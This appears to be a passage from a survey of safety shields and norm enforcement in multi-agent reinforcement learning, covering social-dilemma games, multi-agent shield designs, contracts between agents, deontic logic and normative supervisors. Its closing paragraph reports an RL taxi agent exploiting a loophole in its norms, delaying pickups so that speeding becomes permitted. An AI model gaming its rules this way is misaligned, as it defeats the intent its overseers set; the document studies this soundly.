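If A is above 1, the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5, but any effort level that all five players share is also an equilibrium. Suppose three players have shields that require an effort of 5, and the two free players choose 0. Each shielded player loses 5, and neither free player has a reason to work harder, because neither can raise the lowest effort alone. The same is true of the free players when there are fewer shields. With four shields, the one free player controls the lowest effort and gains A − 1 from each unit it adds, so it has a reason to raise its effort above 0.

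### No tipping point in a social dilemma

In the public goods game, shielding more players never makes it worthwhile for an unshielded player to cooperate. Suppose five players each have an endowment of 1 and the multiplier is 2.5. If k of them contribute, the pot grows to 2.5k and everyone receives 0.5k. A defector also keeps its endowment, so it ends with 0.5k + 1. The group average is 1 + 0.3k.

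| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |

Each shield that turns a defector into a cooperator raises the group's average payoff by 0.3, but most of the benefit goes to the others. An unshielded player that started to contribute would get back 0.5 of the 1 it put in, so it would lose 0.5 a round however many of the others had shields.

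Cooperators always earn 1 less than the defectors beside them. There must be at least three cooperators for them to earn more than they would if everybody defected. An owner of one agent would therefore lose by shielding it, but an owner of three would gain by shielding all three, even if the other two players never contributed. In general, cooperators earn more than they would under universal defection when their number exceeds n / f, the number of players divided by the multiplier.

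With a multiplier of 0.5, forced cooperation makes the group poorer. Each contribution of 1 returns only 0.1 to each player, so the average payoff is 1 − 0.1k when k players contribute. If all five contribute, each ends the round with half of what it started with. Chatterji and Acar's public goods rule would avoid this loss, unlike a fixed rule to contribute.

### Exploiting an agent that cannot retaliate

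A shield that always requires cooperation prevents an agent from threatening to stop cooperating with defectors, a threat that could otherwise sustain cooperation in a repeated social dilemma. Unshielded agents can then defect without losing the shielded agent's cooperation in the next round. Agents in the Stag Hunt don't need this threat, because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium.

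A conditional rule could restore the threat. Suppose the shields of four of the five players above require them to contribute if all five contributed in the previous round, and to defect otherwise. If the free player defects, it earns 3 instead of 2.5 once, and then 1 in every later round. It does better by cooperating if its discount factor is above 0.25. But a learning agent tries out actions at random, and under this rule its first defection would end cooperation permanently. A practical rule would need a way to resume cooperation after a defection. Chatterji and Acar's public goods rule depends only on the multiplier, not on what players did in earlier rounds.

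People also exploit machines that cooperate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them in return, and only when this served their own interests. Participants felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents. *Ophelia Deroy*, a NOMIS Foundation news item on the study, describes nine experiments with five games, four of them classic social dilemmas.

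Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realise that it will cooperate "no matter what". For example, self-driving cars will cause traffic jams of their own if no driver ever lets them in. These experiments did not test shields, but an unconditional rule to cooperate would make an agent just as predictable. The software agents in Chatterji and Acar's games have no guilt to restrain them and respond only to what earns more reward.

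### Pairs with one shielded agent

In the first version of their study, Chatterji and Acar tested partial shielding on the two-player grid world. One agent had the strong rules, which are to walk to the stag, wait for its partner and then hunt. The other had no shield. They trained the pairs for 500 episodes and averaged the results over three runs.

When each agent had its own neural networks, the partly shielded pairs hunted significantly more stags together than unshielded pairs did, and harvested fewer plants. But they also had more failed solo hunts, and their rewards were about the same as without a shield. A pair earns 20 from a joint hunt, loses 2 with each failed solo hunt and forgoes 2 with each plant it passes up, so about ten failures or missed plants cancel out one extra joint hunt.

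The strong rules may cause some of these failures. When the stag is next to both agents, the shielded agent has to step onto it, on the assumption that its partner will do the same. But an unshielded partner might only be passing on its way to a plant. If the partner joins in with probability q, the step's average reward is 10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2, which is negative when q is below 1/6. An unshielded agent could learn to hold back with an unreliable partner, but the shield requires the step even when it leads to a loss on average.

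The free agent has a good reason to cooperate. Its partner waits beside the stag for as long as necessary, so the free agent only has to step onto the stag to earn 10. These are the incentives of the Stag Hunt with one bound player, and they suggest that cooperation would have increased further with more training. Chatterji and Acar report that none of the agents appeared to have finished learning.

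They suggest that the free agent benefits because a shielded partner is more predictable, which makes the environment more stationary. Predictability may speed up learning, but it can't explain why the free agent learns to cooperate. A partner that always harvested plants would be just as predictable, but the free agent would learn to leave the stag alone.

### Influence through shared weights

Some of the pairs were also connected through parameter sharing, which means training several agents with common neural network weights. PPO uses two networks, an actor that produces the policy and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each state. Chatterji and Acar compared pairs with separate networks, pairs with a shared critic, and pairs that shared both networks.

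Sharing only the critic changed little. Pairs that shared both networks hunted far more stags and earned much higher rewards than the other partially shielded pairs, but their results varied widely between runs. They still did worse than pairs with the strong shield on both agents.

A shared actor lets the shield influence the free agent directly. Under the softened Stag Hunt rule from earlier, hunting hare has a safety of 0.1. If the shared actor hunts stag 20% of the time, the shielded agent's safety penalty is 0.30. Raising that rate to 30% lowers the penalty to 0.19, so the penalty pushes the shared weights toward hunting stag. The free agent uses the same actor without a shield, so after this change it hunts stag 30% of the time, even if it has not discovered that hunting stag is worthwhile.

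The influence of shared weights differs from a strategic response, in which an unshielded agent changes its behaviour because its partner's behaviour has changed the rewards. In the Stag Hunt, both favour cooperation. In a social dilemma, the unshielded agent's rewards still favour defecting, but the shared weights can make it cooperate anyway.

It is less clear how the shared weights could have had this effect in the grid world. The strong rules there are strict, so under the learning formula as printed, the safety penalty is always zero and has no effect on the shared actor. The results would be easier to explain if the code instead calculated the penalty from the base policy. That would also fit the unexpectedly low safety scores of the fully shielded pairs.

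Alternatively, sharing networks may help with or without a shield. Both agents then learn from each other's experience and develop the same habits, which could make coordination easier. The first version compared its shared-network pairs with unshielded pairs that had separate networks, so its results could not distinguish the effect of sharing from that of the shield.

Chatterji and Acar think results may vary between runs because the two agents' updates conflict, with those from the shielded agent favouring cooperation and those from the free agent favouring whatever earns more reward. The actor's input shows where each agent is but not which one has the shield, so the actor can't learn a separate policy for each. They propose weighting each update according to whether it comes from a shielded agent.

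Influence through shared weights requires a single trainer for all the agents, so results that depend on it can't show how a shielded agent would affect agents that other people have built. The results for separate networks are more relevant, and they show more joint hunts but no clear gain in reward. But the partners in those experiments still learned alongside the shielded agent. An agent with a fixed policy would respond to its partner's shield only if that policy already took the partner's behaviour into account.

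### Groups of five

The later version of the study extends these tests to groups of five, in both the public goods game and the grid world. Chatterji and Acar varied the number of shielded agents from zero to five and used the same three levels of sharing. The groups with no shields show what sharing does by itself, a comparison missing from the first version. The results appear as bar charts, which show trends better than exact effects.

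A rise in the group's average is weak evidence that shielded agents influence free ones. In the public goods game, each agent that a shield forces to cooperate raises the group's cooperation rate by up to 20 percentage points, even if the free agents behave as before. In the grid world, two shielded agents could hunt together without the other three, if two hunters are enough to catch a stag. Evidence of influence has to come from the free agents' own behaviour. Chatterji and Acar note a similar problem with the safety scores of their partially shielded pairs, where the free agent tends to be much less safe and lowers the average.

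Failed hunts rose in the grid world with five agents too, as expected when some agents follow a hunting plan that the others may ignore. Plant harvesting also increased, although it had fallen in the pairs. The free agents may have harvested more because shielded agents waiting beside a stag leave the plants to them. If so, the free agents would be taking advantage of the shielded agents' restraint without helping them hunt. Alternatively, the shielded agents may have picked up more plants by accident, because the stag reappears elsewhere after every attempted hunt and they have to cross the grid again. Separate plant counts for shielded and free agents would help distinguish these explanations.

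## How can separate shields enforce a rule about joint actions?

The shields described so far mostly enforce rules that an agent can obey by itself. For example, either player can obey "never hunt hare" whatever the other does. Other rules restrict combinations of actions. Two robots must not move into the same square, although either could safely move there alone. Similarly, whether a player breaks a rule against hunting the stag alone depends on the partner's choice.

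*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) contains the smallest example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the rule forbids only the case where both choose 1. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
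| Agent 1 chooses 1 | Allowed, best for the team | Forbidden |

A single shield for both agents could permit all three allowed pairs, but separate shields can't, because each gives its own agent a list of actions and the agents may choose any combination from the two lists. If both lists contain 1, the agents may choose (1, 1). Each shield could instead permit only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent could then choose 1, so only (0, 0) would remain and the team would lose its best outcome.

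The team can recover (1, 0) if agent 2 promises always to choose 0. If agent 2's shield enforces that promise, agent 1's shield can permit both actions, so the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The team still gives up (0, 1), but in this example that doesn't reduce its reward.

Some rules leave separate shields even less choice. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) mention a rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action. In the two-player Stag Hunt, this would mean that both players hunt stag or both hunt hare. Each action is safe only if the partner takes the same one, so cautious shields would permit nothing. If either shield allowed both actions, one of them would break the rule. Unless the players communicate before they act, the shields have to fix both actions in advance.

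### One shield for all the agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended Alshiekh and colleagues' method to several agents by treating them as a single player in the safety game. A central shield checks the combination of actions that all the agents propose. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises only those agents.

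Suppose a blue agent and an orange agent stand next to each other in a corridor, with blue on the left. Each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine combinations cause a collision: blue moves right while orange stays, orange moves left while blue stays, or they move towards each other. If blue stays and orange tries to move left, the shield makes orange stay and gives it a penalty of 1. But it lets both agents move right, although blue would hit orange if orange stayed.

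The guarantee is the same as for a single agent, but every agent has to submit its action and wait for a response at every step. The shield also becomes much harder to compute as the group grows. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

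The second design uses factored shields, each of which covers one region of the map and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross a border only if the shield for its current region allows it to leave and the shield for the next region allows it to join. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Each shield handles only a few agents at a time, so a designer can cover a large map with many small shields.

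The experiments tested both designs on four maps where two agents each had to reach a target without colliding. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent learns independently except where it detects a conflict with others. The table gives the average number of steps to finish after training.

| Map | Fewest possible | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
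| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Both kinds of shield prevented every collision, while the unshielded agents still had a few. The central shield also shortened the route on three of the maps. But the large gain on the MIT map may reflect a weakness of CQ-learning, because simpler independent learners without a shield needed only 20.8 steps there and had no collisions. On the other three maps, these learners collided often. Raising the collision penalty did not reliably prevent this, and on two maps a high penalty made them stop pursuing their targets.

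Factored shields also worked in two navigation tasks with four agents, which was too many for a central shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the second task, the unshielded agents still earned more reward than the shielded ones.

### Dividing a central shield among the agents

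Factored shields still have to coordinate while the agents are acting. Melcer and colleagues removed this need by computing a central shield and then splitting it into one shield per agent. The separate shields must be Cartesian, meaning that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. They must also be unambiguous, meaning that each shield can update its own memory without information about the other agents' actions.

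The second condition can fail even when all the agents see the same thing. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and water sometimes stops flowing through an open valve by chance. An agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether the valve is closed. If the agent's shield needs that information to decide what to permit next, the shield can't operate alone.

The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries adding actions to each agent's list, one at a time. It accepts an action only if every new combination it allows is safe and lets every shield determine the next state. In the corridor, it might start with both agents staying. It can let blue move left but not right, because orange might stay. Likewise, it can let orange move right but not left. Each agent may therefore stay or back away, which gives four of the six joint actions the central shield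 would permit. The other two, in which both agents move in the same direction, require coordination.

Cautious shields would do worse. Each would permit its agent only to back away, because staying put is unsafe if the other agent moves closer. An agent with a wall behind it would have no permitted action.

In the two-by-two example, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the agents. If it starts from (0, 0) and processes agent 1 first, it allows agent 1 to choose action 1 and then forbids that action for agent 2, which preserves the team's best outcome. If it processes agent 2 first, it rules out that outcome. Melcer and colleagues call this kind of priority a "right of way". Their algorithm ignores reward, so it may give the right of way to the wrong agent.

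The separate shields provably enforce the same rule as the central one, without communication between agents once the shields are in place. In experiments, agents with separate shields did about as well as agents with a central shield. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in these grid worlds, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

The method starts from a central shield and does not make that shield any easier to compute. Computing separate shields directly is a hard problem that may be undecidable in some cases, meaning that no algorithm can always solve it. The method also requires the agents to share the same view of whatever matters for the rule. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses the case where agents observe different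 things. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) proposes learning the shields in cooperative settings where nobody has written down a model or a rule.

### Shields that merge and split

The borders between factored shields can delay agents. Suppose one agent wants to follow another across a border. The first shield has no information on whether the second shield will admit the agent in front, so it makes the agent behind wait in case the one in front stops. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attach the shields to agents instead of places. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and this shield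 splits again when they move apart.

This saves computation when the agents are spread out. If they all gather in one place, the shields merge into one central shield and no computation is saved. The agents also have to share information with a merged shield while they act.

On grid maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues then tested groups of up to 12 agents that moved with momentum through an open space, which factored shields could not cover. In a task where 12 agents had to spread out to their targets, agents trained with a penalty for collisions collided 38 times on average in testing, while shielded agents never collided. Control barrier functions, another method that restricts unsafe movements, also prevented every collision. Their average reward was −138, compared with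 −129 for the dynamic shield, but results varied by about 10 either way.

The shields in these tests used an accurate model of how the agents move. When the shields used a model learned from experience instead, the safety rate with eight agents stayed above 90%, which is well short of a guarantee.

Looking only k steps ahead weakens the guarantee even when the model is accurate. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such shields don't keep agents safe indefinitely. As with Könighofer and colleagues' shields, a danger more than k steps away can become unavoidable before the shield detects it. Xiao and colleagues' proof shows that each step within a shield's window is safe, but not that a safe action will still exist when the shield recomputes. The objection therefore seems right, although in the main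 tests Xiao and colleagues' agents had a strong brake and didn't run into the problem.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid both communication and the central shield by letting each shield rely on guarantees that other shields enforce. Their main example is a line of ten cars, where a computer controls every car except the front one. Each second, a car can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and it must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front.

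A middle car can't guarantee on its own that it will keep its distance from the car in front, because if the car behind hits it, both cars come to a halt. But the car at the back has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it never hits the car ahead. Given that guarantee, the next car's shield can guarantee the same for the car ahead of it, and so on up the line.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each agent guarantees that it will follow its own rule, assuming the others follow theirs. The guarantees are ordered to prevent circular arguments. Without this order, agent A might follow its rule only if B does, and B only if A does, and both conditions would still hold if neither followed its rule.

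Separate shields are much faster to compute than a central one because each only has to consider what its own agent can observe. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full problem, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars.

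Ordering the agents can also help them learn. If each agent's experience depends only on agents earlier in the order, the designer can train them one at a time, so none has to adapt to partners that are still changing. In the ten-car line, this cascading method reduced the total cost, based on the distances between cars, to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded policy reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

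Each agent in this method minimises its own cost, so the group may do worse than it could. The method also requires one-way dependence between agents. The designer has to write the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

### Promises that depend on each other

A fixed order doesn't suit agents that have to rely on each other, so Adalat and colleagues check all the promises at once. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract, though no agent pays another to accept it. The promises in a contract must together imply the shared rule, and separate shields must be able to keep all of them from the start.

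The second test works backward to eliminate positions, as in an ordinary safety game, but each position also records the status of every promise. The algorithm removes a position if a promise is already broken there, or if no set of separate action lists, one per agent, keeps every possible outcome within the remaining positions. If the starting position remains, the test certifies the contract, and each agent's shield permits the actions on its own list.

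The agents can safely rely on each other's promises because the proof goes one time step at a time. All the promises hold at the start. If they all hold at one step, the lists permit only combinations of actions that keep them all at the next, so they hold at every step.

In the two-by-two example, "agent 2 always chooses 0" and "agent 1 always chooses 0" would both pass. They permit the same number of joint actions, but only the first includes the team's best outcome. The algorithm therefore certifies a library of contracts before training and chooses between them during training based on the reward they bring.

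It makes this choice with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records their average return. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest score:

score = average return + β √( log(1 + N) / n )

Here n is the number of blocks run under that contract and N is the total number of blocks. Both counts and the average give less weight to older blocks, because the agents keep improving and early scores soon go out of date. With the discount of 0.95 per block that Adalat and colleagues used, a result counts about half as much after 14 blocks. The second term favours contracts that the algorithm has not tried recently, and β sets the weight of that term.

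The agents obey the rule throughout this search because every contract in the library is certified and the algorithm changes contracts only between episodes. Agents exchange information only between episodes, to agree on a contract and compare returns. They don't need to communicate while acting if each can work out its own list from what it observes.

Adalat and colleagues also prove that the best safe policy remains available if some contract in the library permits it. This result is limited because a contract could meet the condition by permitting each agent only its optimal action, but writing that contract would require already knowing the optimal policy. They do not prove that the bandit algorithm finds the right contract.

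### How much the contracts helped

They tested the method in six simulated environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

| Environment | Shared rule | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back until someone reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
| Warehouse | Empty robots make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |
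| Connector | Agents keep off each other's reserved routes | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Car Platoon | Each car keeps a safe distance | 12,001 | 22 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Without promises, a holder could walk away and trap the runner, so the shields keep the runner out of the doorways. Under the certified contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

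The foraging task is closest to the Stag Hunt. Two agents have to load a piece of food together, and an agent that tries alone fails and receives a penalty. When both stand beside the food, loading is safe only if both do it. A contract can commit both agents to loading at that moment.

Ordinary separate shields could not enforce the first three rules in the table. In the other three environments, agents with contracts had higher returns than agents with ordinary separate shields, and their returns approached those of a central learner with a central shield. Adalat and colleagues report these returns only as curves.

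The results support using promises more than they support using a bandit algorithm to choose them. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so the algorithm had nothing to choose between. Elsewhere, at most two of the certified contracts required more than the shared rule, which suggests that few of the options were really different. None of the 15 learning methods compared used a single fixed contract, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of having promises from the benefit of choosing between them.

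The method also loses much of the speed of ordered promises. Its test covers the full state of the environment and the status of every agent's promise, so the test grows quickly with the number of agents. The standard experiments had only two or three controlled agents. Training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary shields, but that comparison leaves out the time spent building the library. Adalat and colleagues leave faster ways of finding good contracts to future work.

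### What cooperation means in these studies

In most of this work, cooperation means coordinating without accidents rather than giving something up for others. Melcer and colleagues give all the agents one shared reward, and Adalat and colleagues aim for the highest total reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues give each agent its own target and reward, but the shields prevent collisions, which hurt both agents involved. The door holders in Pressure Plate earn reward for moving towards their plates, so they give up little by keeping their promise.

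One of Brorholt and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a social dilemma, although they don't present it as one. Ten units in a chemical plant pass material to each other for free but pay for what they buy from outside. The shared rule requires only that the last two units never run empty. Those two can't guarantee this alone, so the shields require every unit to keep some stock. A unit that minimized only its own costs would buy nothing. The shield makes it buy material for the others' benefit, as a shield in the public goods game makes a player contribute.

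These methods leave open which players should contribute to satisfy a joint rule. Suppose that at least three players must contribute in the five-player version of that game described earlier. A contract could name three contributors and leave the other two free. If the free players keep their money, each contributor gets 1.5 and each free player gets 2.5. There are ten ways to name the contributors, and the group's total is 9.5 in every case. A bandit algorithm that maximises the total therefore has no basis for choosing among these contracts, although each player gets more under a contract that doesn't name it than under one that does.

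Promises also work only while every agent's shield stays on. Without agent 2's shield in the two-by-two example, agent 1's shield would still permit 1, and the agents could end up at (1, 1). Cautious shields rule out the best outcome, but either one alone prevents (1, 1). Chatterji and Acar's strong rules for the grid world also depend on the partner's shield.

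## Where do the rules come from, and which social norms can they express?

All the methods so far start from a rule that somebody has already written, but not every norm can be written as a rule that a shield can enforce.

Take two cooperative norms: "never take more than your share" and "help eventually". In temporal logic they look like this.

G(taken ≤ share)
F help

The first is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it. The second is not, because the agent could always help later, so a designer has to add a deadline of k steps:

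help ∨ X help ∨ XX help ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ help

Here Xᵏ stands for k X's in a row. If the duty is to answer every request, the rule becomes

G(request → (help ∨ X help ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ help))

Suppose the agent must help within k = 5 steps and the person asking for help is three steps away. The shield leaves the agent free for two steps and then makes it set off. An agent that earns more reward by doing something else will use both free steps every time and help at the last permitted moment.

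The first formula also requires someone to decide what counts as a "share", because the shield needs a number. If five players split a pot equally, the number is a fifth of the pot. If a fair share depends on how hungry each player is, the shield needs a way to observe hunger. Other norms can't be written in linear temporal logic (LTL). "Treat a stranger as you would have treated a friend" compares what the agent did with what it would have done in another situation, but whether an LTL formula is true depends only on the sequence of events that happened.

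### What norms add to a list of prohibitions

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, O(p) means that p is obligatory, so O(¬p) means that p is forbidden. An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it as an exception to a prohibition. A list of forbidden actions can express only weak permission.

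*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. People recognise the second part as an exception to the first, but a program needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for instance, moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. These definitions are called constitutive norms, while regulative norms state what an agent must, may or must not do. A constitutive norm could have settled whether "next to" includes diagonal neighbours, which the grid-world rules described earlier left open.

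*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule normally holds but other rules can override it. A theorem prover concludes that an agent has a duty only if a rule that applies in the current situation supports the duty and a stronger rule overrides each applicable rule for the opposite conclusion. The designer states in advance which rules are stronger. Permissions work as "defeaters", rules that can block a prohibition without creating a duty to do the opposite.

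LTL can express exceptions too. The traffic rule could be written as G((red ∧ proceed) → (right ∧ safe)). But each new exception means rewriting the formula, and Neufeld warns that people can make mistakes when translating a complicated set of norms into LTL by hand.

Duties that arise from a violation are harder to express. Suppose that a player must never defect, but if it does defect, it must repay the others in the next round:

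G ¬defect ∧ G(defect → X repay)

This formula is equivalent to G ¬defect alone, because the second part holds automatically if the player never defects. Once a player defects, it has violated the formula even if it repays. If the designer deletes the first part, the formula no longer forbids defecting, so a player that keeps defecting and repaying complies fully. Neufeld and Bartocci's group say that their logic can handle duties that arise from breaking a rule, such as this duty to repay, and that LTL cannot. A strict shield that always works would never need such duties, but soft shields and partly shielded groups do, because their agents sometimes break the rules.

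### When every action is forbidden

Conflicts between norms can leave an agent with nothing it may do. Suppose that several agents live off a common food store, and each may take one portion a day. One agent has already taken its portion when a starving newcomer arrives. The agent can take a second portion for the newcomer or do nothing. Two rules apply:

- **Rule 1:** never take a second portion.
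- **Rule 2:** never stand by while somebody starves.

Treated as a flat list, these rules forbid both actions. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is designed to keep the agent out of such situations, but if a newcomer can arrive at any time, this is impossible and no shield exists for the combined rule. In a strict probabilistic logic shield, both actions would have a safety of 0, so the reweighting formula would divide by zero.

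Ranking rule 2 above rule 1 solves the problem. Rule 2 supports taking the portion and rule 1 opposes it, but rule 2 is stronger, so the prover derives that the agent must take the portion. Without the ranking, neither rule would override the other, and the prover could derive neither duty.

A soft shield can imitate the ranking with numbers. If taking the portion has a safety of 0.1 and standing by has a safety of 0.001, an agent that was equally likely to do either will now take the portion 99% of the time. But the designer has to choose these numbers, because the two rules don't determine them.

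The ranking also leaves open whether the agent did anything wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes two interpretations from the literature. In one, the higher duty creates an exception to the lower one, so the agent has broken no rule. In the other, both duties still apply, and the agent has broken the less important one and might owe the store a portion the next day.

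*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic of branching futures with probabilities, which suits uncertain environments better than LTL, but leaves conflicts between norms to future work.

### Social laws and restraining bolts

The idea of designing norms for artificial agents predates shields. In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain states, as traffic laws do. A useful law must also leave every agent able to reach its goals if the others obey. A law against all movement would prevent collisions but fail this test. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm can find one quickly for every large system.

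A social law works if the agents' designers build it in. Restraining bolts, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, act on a learning agent through its reward. The designer writes the rule as a temporal formula, an automaton checks the agent's behaviour against it, and the agent receives extra reward when it satisfies the formula. Unlike a shield, a restraining bolt doesn't block actions, so the agent can break the rule while learning and may keep breaking it if that brings more reward.

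Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the method to social, ethical and legal norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. This matters for duties that arise only after a violation, such as repaying after defecting, because a reward for repaying would give the agent a reason to defect first. With a penalty of 1 for defecting and another 1 for failing to repay, an agent that never defects loses nothing, one that defects and repays loses 1, and one that defects without repaying loses 2. In case studies, the adapted bolts captured these duties, as well as exceptions and obligations with a time element.

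### The normative supervisor

A normative supervisor filters an agent's actions, as a shield does, but it works out at run time which ones are permitted. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested one on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, which forbids eating ghosts. Eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points in the ordinary game, so the ban lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

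At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves. Constitutive norms connect the moves to the rule. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a frightened ghost is within one cell of the square that Pac-Man would enter. This is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may move elsewhere. The theorem prover derives which moves are forbidden, the supervisor removes them, and the agent picks the best of the rest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor chooses the "lesser evil" by giving each one a score:

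score = norms complied with − norms violated

This score counts every norm equally, so it can prefer one serious violation to two trivial ones.

The supervisor checks only the next move, so Pac-Man can walk into a position where it can't avoid a violation. In a "vegetarian" version, where Pac-Man may eat only one kind of ghost, the agent complied fully only after Neufeld and Bartocci's group studied the recorded violations and added more norms. Alshiekh and colleagues' method checks for such positions in advance, but unlike the supervisor, it needs a model of how the ghosts move. A designer can also change the supervisor's norms without retraining the agent.

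Alcaraz also points out that when every move is forbidden, the agent can't tell which one will lead to the fewest violations later, because it learned to maximise its score, not to predict violations.

Neufeld's 2022 method deals with this by using the supervisor during training. The supervisor punishes the agent for forbidden actions instead of blocking them, and the agent learns separate estimates of its future reward and punishments. In a simplified Pac-Man game, Neufeld replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to be "benevolent" and norms that defined the term. The agent learned the same behaviour as under the simple ban. Two ways of combining the estimates led to the same policy, and the size of the punishment made no difference. However, the agent has to violate norms during training to learn from the punishments, and a shield would prevent those violations.

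### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz extends this approach to cases where several stakeholders disagree about when a norm applies. The system, called π-NoCCHIO, has a component that judges the agent. Each stakeholder has a model, called an avatar, that contains its arguments. These arguments can attack a norm or each other.

In Alcaraz's main example, an autonomous taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The police's avatar replies that the exemption doesn't hold when a parking space is nearby. The system accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. When the taxi is next to a nearly empty car park, the police's argument defeats the company's, so stopping violates the norm.

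The agent learns separate estimates of its reward and its violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi about to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
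| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi keeps driving at 50 km/h. It will not commit an extra violation for any reward, although Alcaraz also offers a variant that allows a fixed number of them.

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10 by 10 grid with three norms, which forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After 2 million training steps, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points available without one. It missed the other two points because it couldn't detect exactly when morning would end, which affected whether it could pick up its passenger. In a second version of the game, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points. These results show that the parts work together, but Alcaraz wrote the norms and arguments by hand and compared the system only with a variant of itself.

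After training, the avatars can be removed to protect the stakeholders' private information. The agent then relies on what it has learned, and because nothing blocks a forbidden action, it lacks the guarantee that a shield provides.

### Agents that create their own exceptions

The taxi with the perfect score used a loophole. In that version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. So the taxi waited until evening to pick anyone up. This broke no norm, and a shield with the same rules would have allowed it.

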